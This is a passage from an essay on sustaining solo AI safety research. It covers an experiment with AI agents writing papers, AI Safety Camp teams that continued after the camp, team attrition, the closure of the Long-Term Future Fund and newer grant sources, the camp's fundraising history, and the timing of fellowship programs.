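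The agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It found many of the same faults as the human experts, but it listed the fatal ones among numerous minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, even though both agents had more than half of their credit left. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool's favorable reviews of their early drafts.

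People do all of this too, especially when they have spent months on a project. The experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good paper, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents' own reviewer also rated the papers too highly, usually as weak rejections, when the experts had no doubt that they should be rejected.

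These results suggest that, for a solo researcher, experienced judgment is now scarcer than engineering labor. The agents used between a third and two-fifths of their credit, or roughly $1,000 to $1,200 per paper plus the cost of the processors. Many small grants could cover that, and it pays for engineering that might otherwise need several part-time teammates. An experienced person's opinion on whether the result matters is much harder to buy. Cale's warning that accountability may lead people to keep a promise to do the wrong thing applies even more strongly when an agent can do it in six days.

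Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

Until they do, a solo researcher should ask teammates for different help. Someone who joined a project to write code could instead spend some time choosing the dataset, or arguing for a stronger test before everyone gives up on an idea. The researcher can also ask much less of an expert. A model can produce ten objections to a two-page plan in a few minutes, and the researcher can fix the easy ones and send the expert the plan with the rest. The expert only has to say which objection, if any, is serious enough to end the project,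 and whether the model missed a worse one. A busy person is much more likely to answer that than a request for comments on a 30-page draft.

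## What lasts after a program ends

An expert who has followed a project for a year can judge the next draft much faster than a newcomer can. Few solo researchers get feedback from the same expert for that long, because most programs that bring people together last between a weekend and a few months. Afterward, the team, the project, the researcher's income and the host organization can each continue or stop, and they often stop at different times. A team can break up while one member carries on its project, and a researcher may still have months of grant money left when the program that helped them win it runs out of funding.

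### Teams that outlasted AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organizers know of several teams that kept working after their edition ended. Teams that broke up quietly are harder to find, so the four below are closer to best cases than typical ones. Most of the funding figures come from AI Safety Camp's appeal for the 2026 edition. The 2025 figure comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which lists grants recommended to the donor Jaan Tallinn.

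| Team | First edition | What continued | Known funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modeling Cooperation | 3rd, 2019 | The group, still raising money in 2025 | $240,000, plus $66,000 recommended in 2025 |
| Goal-directedness | 4th, 2020 | Three of the four members | None listed |
| Multi-objective decision-making | 5th, 2021 | The project, through two more editions | $46,000 |
| Modularity | 6th, 2022 | The project, for two more years | At least $125,000, then jobs at Apollo Research |

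The goal-directedness team studied what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Michele Campolo wrote a second series of posts after the camp ended. But Shimi was already working on the subject when he applied, and Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers, thought he would probably have written a similar amount without the camp. The camp may therefore have added collaborators to a project that would have continued anyway.

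The modularity team of Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall asked why neural networks and living things develop separate parts. In a comment under AI Safety Camp's appeal, Bushnaq said that the project ran for two more years, first on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and then at Apollo. Apollo took on the project as well as the researcher, which is about the best outcome a solo researcher can hope for.

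The multi-objective team kept its project going by returning to the program, which gave the work a new start date and deadline each time. The team published a short review during the fifth edition, another post during the sixth, and a journal paper from the seventh.

Modeling Cooperation has lasted longest, but its known funding averages only about $51,000 a year over six years. That is less than the roughly $80,000 the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid to support one researcher for a year, and the group began with three people. Some of the 2025 money depended on other donors matching it.

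### When members find jobs

Most camp teams can't pay members to stay. A member who starts a full-time job no longer has the hours they spent on the project, and often has a manager who wants them to think about something else. The others then have more work and one fewer person who understands the code. The best members are probably the first to leave, as happened at EleutherAI.

Suppose each member has a chance *p* of leaving in any six months. The chance that all *n* members are still there after *t* such periods is

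(1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

With four members and a 20% chance of leaving, the team changes quickly:

| Time since the program | All four remain | At least two remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 41% | 97% |
| 1 year | 17% | 86% |
| 2 years | 3% | 54% |

The 20% is invented, and real departures aren't independent, since one person's exit can discourage the rest. Still, a project that two people can continue is much more likely to survive than one that needs all four. A lead can prepare for departures by making sure at least two members can run every experiment, and by agreeing before the final presentation on who may publish the results if the others leave.

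A member's departure can be a success for the program but a setback for the project lead. In the discussion under AI Safety Camp's January 2024 funding warning, Linda Linsefors argued that most of the camp's value came from the skills people gained, so its direct outputs were a poor measure of that value. On that view, a member who gets a safety job the week after the camp has done very well. But the lead, who spent months recruiting and teaching that person, may have to start again.

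Sometimes a new job in a related field makes it easier for a researcher to stay involved in the old project. Marcel Mir joined the ninth edition after a law degree and worked on a simple way to document the data used to train AI models. His team submitted the idea to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. When he described this in early 2025, he was about to join a policy organization in Brussels, and the team was still in touch with people working on the EU's code of practice for AI.

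### From one program to the next

One participant described a longer route in a comment under Arb Research's assessment. They left a job and spent four months learning and working on an AI Safety Camp project. Their mentors were often on EleutherAI's server, so the participant began spending time there too, while also taking an introductory AI safety course. They then attended two successive phases of MATS. When they commented, they had been doing independent research for about a year and had funding for another eight and a half months.

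The host changed several times, but the stages overlapped. The participant got to know people at EleutherAI while the camp was still running, so they didn't have to look for a new community after it ended. Other participants can easily do the same, and it takes much less effort than starting a search after the last meeting.

Their income was less secure. A year of work plus eight and a half months of funding is longer than most fellowships, but they still couldn't count on having the same income in a year. Selective programs also kept accepting them. A person turned down after the camp would have had the EleutherAI server and perhaps a few friends, but no obvious next step.

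### Individual grants after the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for many such years, announced its closure in August 2026. According to EA Funds, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was about $43,000.

The fund's managers were stepping back to do other work. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, also explained that the grants he was most excited about, such as grants to individuals, were often the most legally complicated for the charity that hosted it. Those grants took a disproportionate amount of time, so small grants to people without an employer are hard to make even when a funder likes the applicant.

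The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and takes applications year-round. It began with about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of the old fund's average size or six of $150,000, the top of the new fund's usual range. It hopes to raise much more.

Individuals can still apply, but EA Funds now puts more emphasis on helping founders get started. It argues that AI safety has plenty of ways to train people and too few organizations to employ them. It describes its grants as early-stage and tolerant of failure, which should help someone with a risky first project. A researcher who wants a third year on the same theoretical question may find it harder to fit that description. Applicants should have some savings, because EA Funds warned that replies would be slow in the first few months. It promised a first report on its performance before the end of the year.

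The old fund's managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which is also open to individuals. Lightcone Commons expected to give away $15–25 million in its first round, which is large compared with the $35 million the Long-Term Future Fund distributed in about nine years. Organizations will also compete for that money, so it is hard to say whether individuals will get more than before.

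Established individuals can already raise much larger sums. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, who put his 2021 income at about $90,000 in his guide to independent work. The money was to go through the charity Lightcone Infrastructure. David Lorell and James Payor had similar arrangements, at $230,000 and $202,000. These grants may cover more than one person's salary. They show that long-term independent research is possible for someone with a track record and a charity willing to receive the money, but newcomers usually have neither.

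### How AI Safety Camp has survived

The camp has had much the same problem as its participants. After FTX collapsed in 2022, the organizers set aside $255,000 in case they had to return FTX money. In 2023 they froze a year's salaries for three staff. Their operations coordinator left, and Ellen and Linsefors ran the 2024 edition as volunteers.

In January 2024, AI Safety Camp announced that its current edition might be its last. The organizers no longer had the savings to run another without pay. Five donors had offered $7,000 on the funding platform Manifund, but they would get it back unless the total reached $28,000. Even that would pay only for a minimal version with no continuous support for teams.

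Some readers thought funders were right to stay away. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed an earlier edition for the Long-Term Future Fund, was unexcited by almost all of its research directions and leads. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, then recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the fund's older grants to the camp, but believed the quality of the leads had fallen markedly. Linsefors defended accepting a wide range of projects because nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. She agreed that the camp could do more to help leads improve their projects if it had more staff.

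Both could be right, but a camp with such varied projects is hard to fund through a few expert grantmakers, because each will probably dislike most of the projects.

The January appeal succeeded, and later that year the organizers also found money for back pay. According to Ellen's final report, the 2025 edition cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organizers and $76,000 in stipends. The camp still had to raise money each year. The totals below add up the donations on his Manifund page as of late November 2026.

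| Appeal | Gifts | Total raised on Manifund | Largest gift | Its share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th edition (2025) | 35 | $68,463 | $15,000 | 22% |
| 11th edition (2026) | 25 | $45,185 | $20,000 | 44% |
| 12th edition | 5 | $40,290 | $40,000 | 99% |

The appeal for the 11th edition, in January 2025, included a $15,000 fallback, under which the organizers would skip the full program, live on $18,000 each, and support about 10 projects until grants returned. They raised enough for the full program, but Linsefors left. She said she was tired of organizing, as she usually is after running the same event a few times, and that nothing was wrong with the camp, so more money might not have kept her.

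On 24 January 2026, AI Safety Camp's Manifund appeal for its 12th edition had raised nothing toward its $20,000 minimum, with 41 days left. One donor then gave $40,000, and four small gifts followed. The appeal passed its minimum but reached only 45% of its $90,000 goal.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match up to $110,000 in donations. The camp had already raised $20,000 through its separate donation page, and after the large gift it reported that $50,000 of the offer was still unclaimed. Unless donors gave by another route before the deadline at the end of March, nearly half of the matching money expired. With matching, the Manifund appeal brought in about $80,000. The organizers had estimated the basic cost of the 12th edition at up to $126,000, apparently including matched money.

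The fund had also recommended $90,000 without a matching condition, which may cover the gap, and the application dates published for November suggest that the edition is going ahead. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund had three panels of evaluators in 2025, and the entire recommendation for the camp came from one panel of three people. The main panel, with six members, recommended nothing for the camp. The two named members of the panel that supported it were Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer whose praise the camp quotes in its appeals, and Nell Watson, who had worked on projects at the camp over several editions. The published table doesn't show how each of them rated it.

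Organizers' time is also scarce. Before the 2026 AI Safety Camp, Robert Kralisch reviewed 31 research proposals and accepted 19. The camp wanted a third organizer so that he could spend longer on each proposal, but would start recruiting only if it raised more than $40,000 for that purpose. Organizer time was also the main limit in Bogotá, though only for a single weekend.

A solo researcher can therefore plan to attend the next camp, but shouldn't make a three-year project depend on three more camps. If the camp closed, its former participants would still know each other, but they would no longer have someone else to find them a new team each year.

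### One long program or several short ones

Attending several programs in a row is hard, partly because they run at the same time. MATS (2026) lists its winter program as 19 January to 10 April 2027. LASR Labs, where small teams write a research paper, runs from 11 January to 9 April, and the in-person fellowship at Cambridge ERA:AI (2026) runs from 18 January to 26 March. These programs are full-time, so a researcher can attend only one and then has to wait for the next round.

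The wait for a program to start can also be longer than the program. MATS closed its applications on 6 September, 19 weeks before the start of a program that lasts less than 12 weeks. Its stipend of $6,400 a month comes to about $17,000 for the whole program, and fellows also get housing and meals. That is generous support for one winter, but a fellow with nothing arranged for April would need to start applying again soon after arriving.

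Starting a new program also takes time. Suppose a researcher needs three weeks to meet a new team, agree on a question and learn its tools, and two weeks at the end to write up and present the work. A 52-week program would leave 47 weeks for research, while four 13-week programs would leave only 32, even with no gaps between them. If the researcher kept the same question throughout and could start each program in one week instead of three, the four programs would leave 40.

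Short programs have the advantage of repeated scrutiny, which this calculation leaves out. Each new group looks at the project afresh, and each application makes the researcher explain why it is still worth doing. A single friendly team could let a bad project continue for a full year. Möhn thought he had lost time by jumping between research areas. He might have done well to stay on one question through a series of programs, with new critics in each.

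Contacts can preserve some of what would otherwise be lost between programs. Arb's survey suggests that participants often stay in touch with a handful of people. Apollo Research is the clearest example of what these contacts can lead to. AI Safety Camp lists two of Apollo's founders and four other employees as former participants, and one of them reported in early 2024 that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended. Bushnaq and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, were on different teams in the same edition. They may have met some other way, and people who apply to safety camps were likely to end up at the same few employers anyway. But watching someone work for three months gives a much better basis for hiring them than an application form does.

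Contacts preserve the research itself less well. Three years later, a former teammate can still write a convincing reference, but will probably have forgotten details such as which dataset had the wrong labels.
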